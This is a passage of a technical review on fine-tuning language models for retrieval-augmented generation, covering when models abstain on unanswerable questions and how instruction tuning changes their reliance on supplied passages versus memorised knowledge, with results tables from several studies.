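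Removing the conversations lowered the score by 5.2 points, and about two-thirds of that loss came from QuAC and DoQA, the datasets with many unanswerable questions. DoQA alone fell from 51.94 to 31.68. The model therefore probably learns when to abstain from the conversations, although they also provide most of its practice at writing full answers to follow-up questions.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training should include retrieved chunks, since the model has to read them in use. They used NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, in which each training passage had been a summary containing the answer. They added four chunks retrieved from the full text to each summary. The average score rose from 42.33 to 42.91 on the five datasets that need retrieval, but fell from 65.96 to 65.16 on the other five. They conclude that retrieved chunks don't help across a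 wide range of tasks, but the evidence is narrow because they changed only one dataset and always kept the summary. They avoided training on the top five chunks alone because those might not contain the answer, and training the model to give it anyway "could encourage hallucination", an objection that also applies to RA-DIT.

### How many unanswerable examples?

Liu and colleagues varied the number of unanswerable turns and measured how often the model abstained on unanswerable questions and how often it answered answerable ones. The table gives both rates as percentages.

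| Model | QuAC: abstained | QuAC: answered | DoQA: abstained | DoQA: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatQA-1.0-70B, 1,000 turns | 75.1 | 86.7 | 64.5 | 81.3 |
| 1,500 turns | 77.7 | 83.9 | 68.8 | 78.7 |
| 2,000 turns | 77.6 | 84.1 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| 2,500 turns | 73.8 | 83.9 | 66.5 | 79.3 |
| 1,500 synthetic turns | 55.4 | 90.4 | 45.1 | 88.5 |
| ChatQA-1.5-8B | 63.4 | 95.2 | 62.8 | 80.9 |
| ChatQA-1.5-70B | 48.3 | 96.9 | 52.2 | 90.0 |
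| GPT-4-0613 | 83.5 | 91.4 | 74.3 | 73.8 |

The "answered" columns count any answer, including a wrong one, and cover only questions for which the retriever found the right passage.

Increasing the number of unanswerable turns from 1,000 to 1,500 made the model abstain more often on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the change mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Adding more turns after that didn't help. The paper says that a small number of unanswerable examples greatly improves abstention, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained without any, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

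The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. The model trained with synthetic turns abstained on 55.4% of QuAC's unanswerable questions, compared with 77.7% for the model trained with human-written turns, though their ChatRAG Bench scores were almost the same. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to the higher quality of the human annotations. Another possible reason is that deleting whole chunks removes most of the text on the question's subject, which makes the missing answer too easy to notice.

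The Llama 3 versions gave the most worrying result. ChatQA-1.5-70B had the best overall score of any model in the study, but it answered about half the questions whose answers weren't in its documents. Liu and colleagues say the Llama 3 models tend to fall back on their own knowledge when the context lacks the answer, but they don't test this explanation by comparing these answers with the models' closed-book answers. If they are right, a model with more stored knowledge needs more training to abstain, and its rising benchmark score can hide its failure to abstain.

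These tests check whether a model says an answer is missing instead of supplying one from memory or guessing, which is one part of faithfulness. ChatQA's experiments don't check whether a model accepts a passage's answer when it contradicts what the model remembers. A model could learn to say the answer is missing when it sees only the article about Norvale's ferries, and still answer "Okafor" after reading that Lind has taken over.

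### ChatQA 2 and RankRAG

NVIDIA researchers extended the recipe twice in 2024, once to handle longer documents and once to choose between passages. *ChatQA 2* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2024) raised Llama 3's maximum input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and added a third stage of training on long texts. To make some of these texts, the researchers took a full-length book or script and inserted, at a random point, a summary that answers the question. The answer is always present in these examples, so they train the model to find it rather than to notice when it is missing.

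On the nine ChatRAG Bench datasets, the 70-billion-parameter ChatQA 2 scored 56.30, slightly below ChatQA-1.5's 57.14. Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of training the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 52.50 on ChatRAG Bench when trained in three stages and 48.55 when trained in a single run on all the data mixed together. The order of the data may matter, but each stage also repeats the data from earlier stages, so the three-stage model was trained more on that earlier data.

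Yu, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *RankRAG*, trained one model both to pick out useful passages and to answer from them. They added three kinds of example to ChatQA's second stage:

- Questions with five passages, at least one containing the answer. The others are search results that may share many words with the question without answering it.
- About 50,000 pairs of a question and a passage, where the target is "True" if the passage is relevant and "False" if it isn't.
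- Questions with five passages, where the target lists the relevant ones.

For each question, the retriever supplies up to 100 passages. The model ranks them by the probability it assigns to "True" and answers from the few highest-ranked passages.

With Llama 3 8B, RankRAG averaged 52.6 on nine tests, compared with 49.6 for ChatQA-1.5. When Yu and colleagues skipped the ranking step but kept the same trained model, the average fell to 49.8. Nearly all the improvement over ChatQA therefore came from giving the model better passages, rather than from the model using them better. When they trained a model on the same data but gave it each retrieved passage separately, as in RA-DIT, it scored 48.1, which supports giving the model several passages together.

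Training a model to answer from documents doesn't seem to teach it which documents are relevant. Yu and colleagues used ChatQA-1.5 8B to re-rank search results for Natural Questions, and recall among the top five passages fell from the retriever's 74.9% to 68.2%. Re-ranking with RankRAG instead raised recall to 80.3%.

The same paper shows how a model can score lower on an accuracy benchmark because it declines to answer. GPT-4-0613 scored 84.8% on TriviaQA without passages and 75.0% with them. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, its score fell from 29.8% to 14.4%. Yu and colleagues explain that GPT-4 may refuse to answer when the passages have no relevant information, and exact-match scoring counts a refusal as an error. A developer who picks a model by such scores may therefore choose one that answers from memory more often.

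### Deciding whether a passage is sufficient

ChatQA's developers knew which training documents lacked the answer because they had deleted it. With ordinary search results, a person or a model has to judge whether the answer can be found there. Joren and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments made a small model guess more, define passages as sufficient for a question if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in them.

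Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage says only that he lives in Paris. The passage is insufficient, because this could be Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

The definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so even Norvale's old company page is sufficient for the question of who runs the company. This lets a system apply the definition without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 question-passage pairs. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the passage matched the labels only 80.9% of the time.

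Joren and colleagues then had five models answer the same 115 questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for the other 52. The results are given as percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
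| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

The models abstained on half to three-quarters of the questions whose answers were missing from the passages. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were so few questions, but the models that were better at answering when the passages contained the answer were clearly not always better at abstaining.

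A system that abstains whenever the passages are insufficient can discard many correct answers. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 49.4% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others combined the passage with what the model had learned in training. For example, one question asks which role the star of the film "Claudine's Return" played in the sitcom "Married... with Children". The passage lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model has to supply the role from memory.

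As an alternative to fine-tuning, Joren and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict when an answer is wrong, based on whether the passages are sufficient and on the language model's self-reported confidence. The system then withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, and an operator can choose how many to withhold. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label improved accuracy among the answered questions by over 10% at the strictest settings, compared with using confidence alone. The label made no difference for Gemma on Musique. Because this approach leaves the language model's weights unchanged, it can't damage the model's other skills.

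### Training with and without refusals

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, compared the same training with and without unanswerable questions, which ChatQA did not do. Their method, Trust-Align, trains on 19,000 pairs of good and bad responses with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. For an unanswerable question, the good response is a refusal and the bad one is an answer. The bad responses are real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. To create unanswerable questions, the team chose documents that resemble the ones with the answer but don't contain it.

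Song and colleagues also changed how to score answers, counting only the facts that the documents support. Suppose a full answer has four facts and the documents contain two of them. Under ordinary recall, a faithful model can score at most 50%, while a model that adds the other two from memory can score 100%. With the new scoring, both can reach 100%, so adding facts from memory gives no advantage.

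The abstention score is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing. Each F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's answers or refusals that were appropriate. Recall is the share of questions calling for an answer or a refusal that received one. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, the documents could answer 610 of 948 questions. A model that always answers therefore has a precision of 0.643 and a recall of 1 for answering, which gives an F1 of 0.783. Its F1 for refusing is 0, so its average is 39.15 out of 100.

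| Model on ASQA | Questions answered (%) | Abstention score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained without refusals | 100 | 39.15 | 77.37 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with refusals | 65.3 | 66.12 | 83.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained without refusals | 100 | 39.15 | 81.39 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with refusals | 56.4 | 65.49 | 88.26 |

Both models answered every question when their training had no refusals, which is strong evidence that models need unanswerable examples to learn when to abstain. Trust-Align made one model less cautious and the other more cautious. With two worked examples in the prompt and no Trust-Align training, Llama 3 8B answered 1.5% of the questions and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 92.1%. After Trust-Align, they answered 56.4% and 59.5%.

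DPO may not be necessary to teach a model to abstain. On ASQA, Llama 3 8B had an abstention score of 66.06 with supervised fine-tuning alone and 65.49 with DPO. Its citation score was lower without DPO, at 80.95.

The models still made many mistakes. Judging by the published scores, the trained Llama 3 8B refused 65% of the unanswerable ASQA questions, but also 32% of the answerable ones. On ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions that wasn't part of the training, it seems to have refused about 94% of the unanswerable questions and 62% of the answerable ones. Some refusals of answerable questions may be reasonable, because Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the documents support even one fact from the full answer.

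## Does ordinary instruction tuning make models rely more or less on the passage?

Ordinary instruction tuning, which ChatQA and most other RAG recipes build on, teaches a model to follow requests of all kinds, and many of its examples have no passage. Goyal and colleagues tracked models through this training. When a passage contradicted a model's memory, the model followed the passage more often at first, then less and less often, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. The researchers call this pattern context-parametric inversion. The decline may seem surprising, because a passage in the prompt is part of what the user has asked the model to work with.

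### The rise and fall

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they measured the average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, science and reading, and gave the model three kinds of conflict:

- World facts. A passage reports that an earthquake in 2030 led the Afghan government to move the capital from Kabul to Herat, and the question asks for the capital.
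- Biographies. A passage describes how Enrico Fermi, born in Vinci in 1452, painted the "Mona Lisa", and the question asks who painted it.
- Quotes. The model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" instead of "fonder".

Llama-2-7B's context reliance, for example, rose from about 30% before tuning to 60% early on, then fell to 35%. The finished model was slightly more faithful than the untuned one, but much less faithful than it had been partway through training. Some of the early rise probably came from learning the unfamiliar question format, but the later fall is harder to explain that way. Because of this fall, a developer who picks the version with the best benchmark average will tend to pick a less faithful one.

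The fall also occurred when the prompt told the model to answer only from the input context. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but training all the weights gave the same pattern.

### Which examples cause the fall?

Instruction tuning can make a model more likely to answer from memory in general, including on facts that weren't in the tuning data. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention a country or a capital city. Goyal and colleagues removed them, retrained Llama-2-7B and tested it on passages that made false claims about capitals. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so the fall doesn't depend on the tuning data teaching the model the facts that the test contradicts.

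Another possible explanation is that too few examples contain a passage. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include any input text besides the instruction, but training on those alone produced the same fall in reliance on the passage. So did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. The SQuAD result matters most for RAG, because RA-DIT and ChatQA both train on SQuAD or its successor and could show the same fall.

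The effect depended on whether the model needed the passage. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for, a model can answer correctly without using the accompanying overview of his career. A passage can also become unnecessary partway through an answer, because during training the model sees the earlier tokens of the target answer when it predicts the next one. If the task is to list the top scorers from a country named in the passage, the first player's name reveals the country, and the model can continue the list from memory. If the passage is a table of scores for an unfamiliar team, the model needs it throughout the answer.

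To separate the two kinds of example, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict each target with the passage removed. They discarded the 25% of examples with the most predictable targets. With this filter, context reliance barely fell on Alpaca's passage examples and didn't fall on SQuAD. The model trained on the filtered Alpaca data did worse on standard benchmarks than one trained on the full dataset, though it also had far fewer training examples. The filter is also hard to apply to datasets that don't store the passage separately from the question.

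### Why the training reverses direction

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal using a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, predict the next token by combining information from earlier tokens, and attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes.

An input in this small model has three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The first stands for the passage, the second for the subject of the question and the third for what the question asks about it. The score of the correct answer is

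z = σ_c · v_c + σ_s · v_s

where σ_c and σ_s are the attention weights on the passage and the subject, which add up to 1, and v_c and v_s are how strongly each of those tokens points to the answer. "Bangkok" points to the answer because it is the answer. "Thailand" does so only if the model already knows the capital.

Suppose that training changes only the attention weights. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, one example pushes attention towards the passage in proportion to

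σ_c · σ_s · (1 − p) · (v_c − v_s)

A negative result means the example pushes the model towards the subject, and so towards memory. Because of the term (1 − p), an example has little influence once the model gets it right. The last term is positive if the passage points to the answer more strongly than memory does, and negative if memory is stronger.

The numbers in these two training examples are invented. In the first, the passage says which instrument an unknown person plays, so v_c is 4 and v_s is 0. In the second, it gives the capital of Thailand, which the model knows well, so v_c is 4 and v_s is 6. Each question also has nine wrong answers, each scoring 0.

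| Stage and example | Attention on the passage | Probability of the correct answer | Push towards the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: unknown person | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.549 |
| Start: Thailand | 0.50 | 0.94 | −0.029 |
| Later: unknown person | 0.99 | 0.85 | +0.006 |
| Later: Thailand | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.021 |

At the start, the model does badly on the unknown person and well on Thailand. The unknown-person example therefore dominates training, and attention shifts toward the passage on both examples. It shifts further on the unknown person, because each example has the most effect on its own attention weights. Later, the model has little left to learn from that example. It has also become slightly worse on Thailand, because it now relies less on its memory, which was the stronger clue there. The combined effect of the two examples then reverses, and attention starts to move back away from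 the passage.

If a test passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, the passage and the subject lead to different answers, and the attention weights help determine which one the model gives. The model is most likely to follow the passage just before the reversal.

Two features of real instruction data strengthen the shift towards memory. Questions with no passage train the model to rely on what it remembers about the subject, without training it to use a passage. The model also memorises facts from its training passages, so it may stop needing the passage for examples that once required it.

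The proof covers only two training steps and shows that the direction reverses if the first step is large enough. This mechanism can therefore cause an inversion, but the proof doesn't establish that it does so in a model with dozens of layers. Goyal and colleagues did find that average attention to the passage rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. They caution that attention is hard to interpret in deep networks, where information from the passage spreads to other tokens. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence, because the fall largely disappeared after they removed the examples that, according to the theory, cause it.

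Goyal and colleagues also tested a remedy based on this theory. They trained only the query and key matrices, which set a transformer's attention weights, and not the value matrices, which determine what information each token contributes and can store new facts. This made the model rely more on the context for world facts but not for biographies or quotes, and it can lower benchmark scores. They also tried adding passages that contradict the model's memory, which helped only on conflicts similar to the added ones.

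### A later test without the fall

Instruction tuning doesn't always make models rely less on the passage. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) took Llama-3.2-1B through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using newer training data. On conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues, the model gave the passage's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout training.

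The model's size may explain the difference, since a model with 1 billion parameters has less knowledge to use in place of the passage than one with 7 billion. The study could also have missed an early peak, because it saved the model only every 1,000 steps during supervised fine-tuning, which is about as long as the whole Alpaca run in the earlier study. A large and lasting fall would still have shown up.

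The kind of passage that the model used successfully did change. In this model and three others, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the link between correct answers and passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues conclude that models learn to use these features as a shortcut instead of judging whether a passage is relevant. Such passages may instead be easier to read, but that doesn't clearly explain why the link would grow during training while accuracy stays level. Either way, stable average accuracy can hide a growing weakness on long or awkward documents, which are common in search results.

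### Chat templates and attention to the user's text

Instruction tuning usually puts each example into a chat template, which marks text as either the user's or the assistant's. In RAG, the passages normally go in the user's part. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that this marking can make tuned models worse at finding information in the prompt.

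One study used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. In the study's example, the sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The researchers compared eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, before and after their developers had tuned them. Most made more errors after tuning. Without the chat template, the tuned models did much better, and some did better than the untuned versions. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but were less likely to do so when the template marked the text as the user's.

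The effect was modest in some models. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The 7-billion-parameter version recalled 99.2% with it and 99.8% without it.

Wang and colleagues then examined one attention head, a unit that computes its own attention weights, in a middle layer of each model. They chose the head that drew most on the user's text. In every model, the template shifted some of this head's attention from the user's text to the start of the assistant's reply. To test whether this shift caused the errors, they reduced the attention to everything except the user's text. Recall in the 13-billion-parameter model rose to 93.8%, which closed a little less than half of the gap. They had chosen the strength of the adjustment on the same test, so this result may overestimate its benefit. The adjustment also slightly lowered scores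 on DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic with facts from a passage. Lower attention to the user's text therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

They explain the bias much as Goyal does, by arguing that many training examples don't require the user's text. They scored each example by how much the response attended to that text in a small tuned model, TinyLlama. With their chosen threshold, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended on the text.

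Wang and colleagues kept the examples that didn't depend on the user's text, and added a special indicator token to the instructions that did. After training, a developer can add the same token to any prompt where the model should rely on the supplied text. This suits RAG well, because the system can add the token whenever it inserts passages. The table compares ordinary tuning with the indicator method. MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

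| Dataset and model | Hidden sentence: recall (%) | SQuAD: contains the answer (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| ShareGPT, Llama-3-8B | 89.6 → 94.0 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 7.4 → 7.2 |
| UltraChat, Llama-2-7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| UltraChat, Llama-3-8B | 100 → 100 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 7.2 → 6.9 |
| WizardLM, Llama-2-7B | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.8 → 6.2 |
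| WizardLM, Llama-3-8B | 98.5 → 98.7 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 7.1 → 7.5 |

SQuAD scores rose in all six cases, and in three more with TinyLlama, but by less than 3 points. The largest improvement in finding the hidden sentence came with the largest loss in general helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that when few examples carry the indicator, the model also learns the style of those examples. The selection of examples could probably be improved too. They argue that whether an example depends on the user's text varies with what each model knows, yet they used TinyLlama's scores for models up to seven times its size.

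None of these tests involves a knowledge conflict. They show that tuning can make a model overlook text, but not that the indicator would make it accept a passage that contradicts its memory. Lee and colleagues address the shortage of examples more directly by including relevant passages in the instruction data.

### One-line claims and full passages

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared untuned and tuned versions of three small models on the same false claims, each presented in a terse and a coherent version. The terse version states the claim in one sentence, for example that Tokyo is the capital of Russia, then repeats the sentence without its last word, which the model has to supply. The coherent version adds supporting details, for example that an official website lists Tokyo as the capital and that the government sits there. The table shows context reliance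 as a percentage.

| Model | Terse: untuned | Terse: tuned | Coherent: untuned | Coherent: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning lowered context reliance by 41 to 50 points for the terse claims, but by only 0.5 to 12 points for the coherent ones. When given the terse claims, the tuned models usually gave the remembered answer, and sometimes gave neither that answer nor the claim's.

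Pandere and colleagues then asked whether tuning had created new mechanisms for handling conflicts or adjusted existing ones. They scored every attention head by how much a small change in its output would move the model between the passage's answer and the remembered one. On the terse claims, the untuned and tuned versions of each model shared eight or nine of their ten most influential heads. Only two or three heads in each model switched between favouring the passage and favouring memory.

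To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers disabled the five that most favoured the passage. In the untuned models, context reliance fell by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. Disabling random heads in the same layers made almost no difference. The same intervention lowered context reliance less in the tuned models, because they rarely followed the terse claims to begin with.

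The researchers conclude that tuning changes the influence of existing heads rather than replacing them. If so, a method that makes an untuned model more faithful by strengthening certain heads should also work on its tuned version. The evidence comes from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and from facts with one-word answers, mostly about which sport an athlete plays. The heads may also be less stable than these results suggest. Fouilhé and colleagues point to earlier work in which heads switched between promoting the passage's answer and promoting the memorised one after a slight change in the conflict.

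The large drop on terse claims seems to conflict with Goyal and colleagues' results, in which Llama-2-7B finished slightly above where it started. Prompt format probably explains much of the difference. Pandere and colleagues used plain text with no chat template, and an untuned model that completes the second sentence with "Tokyo" may just be repeating a pattern. Goyal and colleagues used each dataset's instruction format, which puts an untuned model at a disadvantage. Comparing a model only before and after tuning can therefore show either more or less reliance on the passage, depending on the prompt.

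### Lost faithfulness or justified doubt?

Pandere and colleagues think it is sensible for tuned models to rely less on terse claims, because the claims are false and unsupported. On this reading, tuning makes models more sceptical and could protect them against an attacker who plants a single false sentence.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, provide some support for this. They presented false claims in 19 ways to models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, testing each model only on claims that contradicted facts it had learned. The tuned models generally accepted fewer of the claims than the untuned ones, although the tuned Qwen3-8B accepted 18.1% more. Averaged over all the models, claims that cited an authority were more persuasive than usual, and claims with "might" or "my brother believes" were less so. A careful reader would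 make the same distinctions. But "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the same claim in the tone an adult might use with a small child were also unusually persuasive, although neither wording adds any evidence.

The coherent passages in Pandere's study raise a similar problem. The tuned models nearly always accepted a fluent description of Tokyo as the Russian capital, although a reader who knows that the capital is Moscow would find it no more believable than a single sentence making the same claim. These passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question. Sun and colleagues found that repetition alone makes models rely more on the context. The models may therefore be responding to repetition and format rather than weighing the evidence.

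Justified doubt can't explain several of the other results. Context reliance also fell in the quote test, where the user asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and makes no factual claim. The sentence about Dolores Park gives the model no reason for suspicion either. And when the prompt asks for an answer based only on the passage, even a sceptical model should report what the passage says. Doubt is more plausible in the biography test, which describes a 20th-century physicist painting "The Last Supper" in Renaissance Italy. Overall, the evidence suggests that instruction tuning can make models less faithful, and that scepticism explains only part of the change.

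For RAG, the main weakness of the sceptical reading is that a model with an outdated memory can't distinguish a false claim from a recent change. Suppose the retriever returns the single line "Daniel Lind now runs Norvale" from a news site. If the model's memory still has Ruth Okafor in that job, the line looks like the false sentences in Pandere's study. All of those sentences were false, so rejecting them was always correct. The study doesn't measure how often the same models would reject a true update, though Pandere and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest giving the model more of the supporting evidence. Here, the system could supply the whole news report instead of one line, but a longer passage would also make the model more likely to accept a page that is wrong.

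## What changes when the same kind of instruction data comes with passages?

Adding relevant passages to instruction data makes a model use passages more but answer worse without one. Lee and colleagues showed this by training pairs of models on the same 29,000 requests and responses, with passages included for only one model in each pair. Their results suggest that models come to rely less on context during ordinary instruction tuning because of the choice of examples, not because of instruction tuning itself.

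### Matched models

The examples come from Self-RAG's training data, which already had supporting passages attached to individual sentences of the responses. Lee and colleagues kept only the examples with relevant passages. For one model they placed each passage just before the sentence it supports, and for the other they left the passages out. Both models were trained on the same target responses, and the loss was computed only on the response tokens.

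They then gave both models passages and tested them on 11 question-answering and fact-extraction datasets. Most of the scores are the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer. For NQ Conflict, which uses counterfactual passages, the correct answer is the one in the passage. Each cell gives the score of the model trained without passages, then the score of the model trained with them.

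| Base model | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict | Datasets with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 | T-REx (69.8 → 60.2), SWDE (82.3 → 81.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 | Natural Questions (48.0 → 46.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 | HotpotQA (60.0 → 54.2), SQuAD (62.7 → 60.5) |

Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 8.6 points on their two hardest datasets, NQ Conflict and CORG, whose passages contain complicated, interrelated facts. Most of that gain came from NQ Conflict, where scores rose by 15.1 points on average, compared with only 2.0 on CORG. Training with passages made the models much more willing to accept a passage's answer, but hardly any better at sorting out a difficult set of passages.

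Scores fell in five of the 33 comparisons. No dataset's score fell for more than one base model, so the losses may be chance differences between training runs. But Llama 2 lost 9.6 points on T-REx, which asks for facts from Wikipedia, so not all the losses are small.

Some of the average gain may also come from familiarity with the format. The model tuned without passages had to handle a new layout as well as read the text. Model size doesn't seem to explain the gain. With LoRA, Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 65.2 to 83.1 on NQ Conflict.

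An earlier version of the study, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), also compared this training with Self-RAG itself, using Llama 2. The simpler method scored 5.9 points higher on average than Self-RAG and two other training methods. So Self-RAG's reflection tokens don't seem necessary for accurate answers when the model is given good passages, although this comparison didn't measure citations, where Self-RAG did best.

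Training with passages did no harm on seven general tests of language and common sense, where Llama 3.1 averaged 68.4 with passages in training and 68.2 without. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), however, the chat model Vicuna-7B's scores for following instructions dropped by 37.9% after it was fine-tuned on tasks that depend on a supplied text. Part of the drop came from shorter responses, but scores also fell considerably among responses of similar length. Lee's seven tests mostly involve choosing the best answer or completing a text, so they could easily miss this kind of damage. Lee's training data also kept the full responses from general instruction sets, which may have protected the models.

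### The passage must stay out of the loss

Passages in the training data can make a model less faithful if the trainers compute the loss on them too. Lee and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1, placing the passages either in the user's request or in the assistant's response.

| Passages in training | Loss computed on | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Response | 57.7 | 60.7 |
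| In the request | Passage and response | 50.3 | 33.6 |
| In the request | Response only | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| In the response | Passage and response | 55.9 | 47.0 |
| In the response | Response only | 61.5 | 72.3 |

The position of the passage made little difference as long as the passage was excluded from the loss. When it was included, the models did worse than one trained without passages, and context reliance on NQ Conflict fell by as much as 27 points.

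Lee and colleagues explain that this loss rewards memorising the passage's contents. This fits the finding that models trained this way did at least as well as the others when they had to answer without a passage. A simpler effect may also contribute. Passages can be longer than the sentences they support, so much of the training goes into writing passages rather than answering from them.

### What changes inside the model

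To look for signs of greater passage use, Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the input received the most attention for each token the models wrote in answer to Natural Questions. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with passages and 23.6% in the model trained without them. In the latter model, the response so far received the most attention for 51.1% of tokens.

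They also ran each question with and without its passage and compared the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer. Their measure was cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Averaged over all layers, it was 0.83 for the model trained without passages and 0.55 for the model trained with them. In the model trained with passages, it fell to about 0.3 in the early layers. The passage therefore changes that model's computation more, and does so from the early layers.

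These measurements are consistent with the test scores but can't explain them. Goyal and colleagues caution that attention is hard to interpret in deep networks. A low cosine similarity shows that the model responds to the passage, but not that it takes the answer from it. The model trained with passages was also never trained on questions without them, so a question alone may have been an unusual input, which could by itself make the model's two sets of hidden states less alike. A stronger test would alter the attention or the hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

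### What the model learns not to store

Without passages at test time, the ranking reversed, and the model trained with passages gave fewer correct answers. The earlier version of the study attributes this to forgetting, since a model that is always given the facts during training doesn't need to recall them and may gradually lose some of what it had memorized.

A second experiment gave somewhat different results. Lee and colleagues made a counterfactual version of each of the 29,000 examples. They reversed the answer if it was "true" or "false", and otherwise had GPT-4o write a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o also wrote a passage of about 100 words to support each new answer. They then trained four models, on the original or the counterfactual facts, with or without passages, and tested each on both sets of facts.

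The model trained on counterfactual answers without passages forgot more of the original facts and remembered more of the false ones than the model that saw the same false answers alongside passages. When the test supplied a passage, the models trained with passages did better, whether the passage's facts were original or counterfactual.

The Norvale example shows why a passage protects the model's memory. Suppose the model gives the target, "Lind", a probability of 0.01 without the news report and 0.90 with it. The push towards the target is one minus its probability, so it is 0.99 without the report and 0.10 with it. Without the report, the model can only respond by memorising the name or guessing more, whereas with the report it can reduce the remaining error by reading better.

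The lower closed-book score may not be a sign of forgetting. The model trained without passages was trained to answer from memory for three epochs, which could have improved its recall while the other model's stayed much the same. The published comparison doesn't include the untuned model, whose score would show whether one improved or the other got worse.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found the same trade-off in a more tightly controlled experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology, always with eight one-sentence documents in the prompt. In one version, all eight supported the correct answer. In another, they came from a different subject, such as economics for a psychology question. The questions and answers stayed the same, so only the documents' relevance varied.

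At test time, the documents supported the correct answer, supported a wrong one, or were absent. The table shows how training with relevant documents instead of irrelevant ones changed the results, in percentage points. The gap is accuracy with supporting documents minus accuracy with misleading ones.

| Model | No documents: accuracy | Gap between supporting and misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −5.4 | +42.8 |
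| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | −6.3 | +18.0 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the 8B model's loss without documents. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this "context addiction". The misleading documents in their test are always wrong, so following them is a mistake, but the same behaviour would be useful in a model whose memory is out of date.

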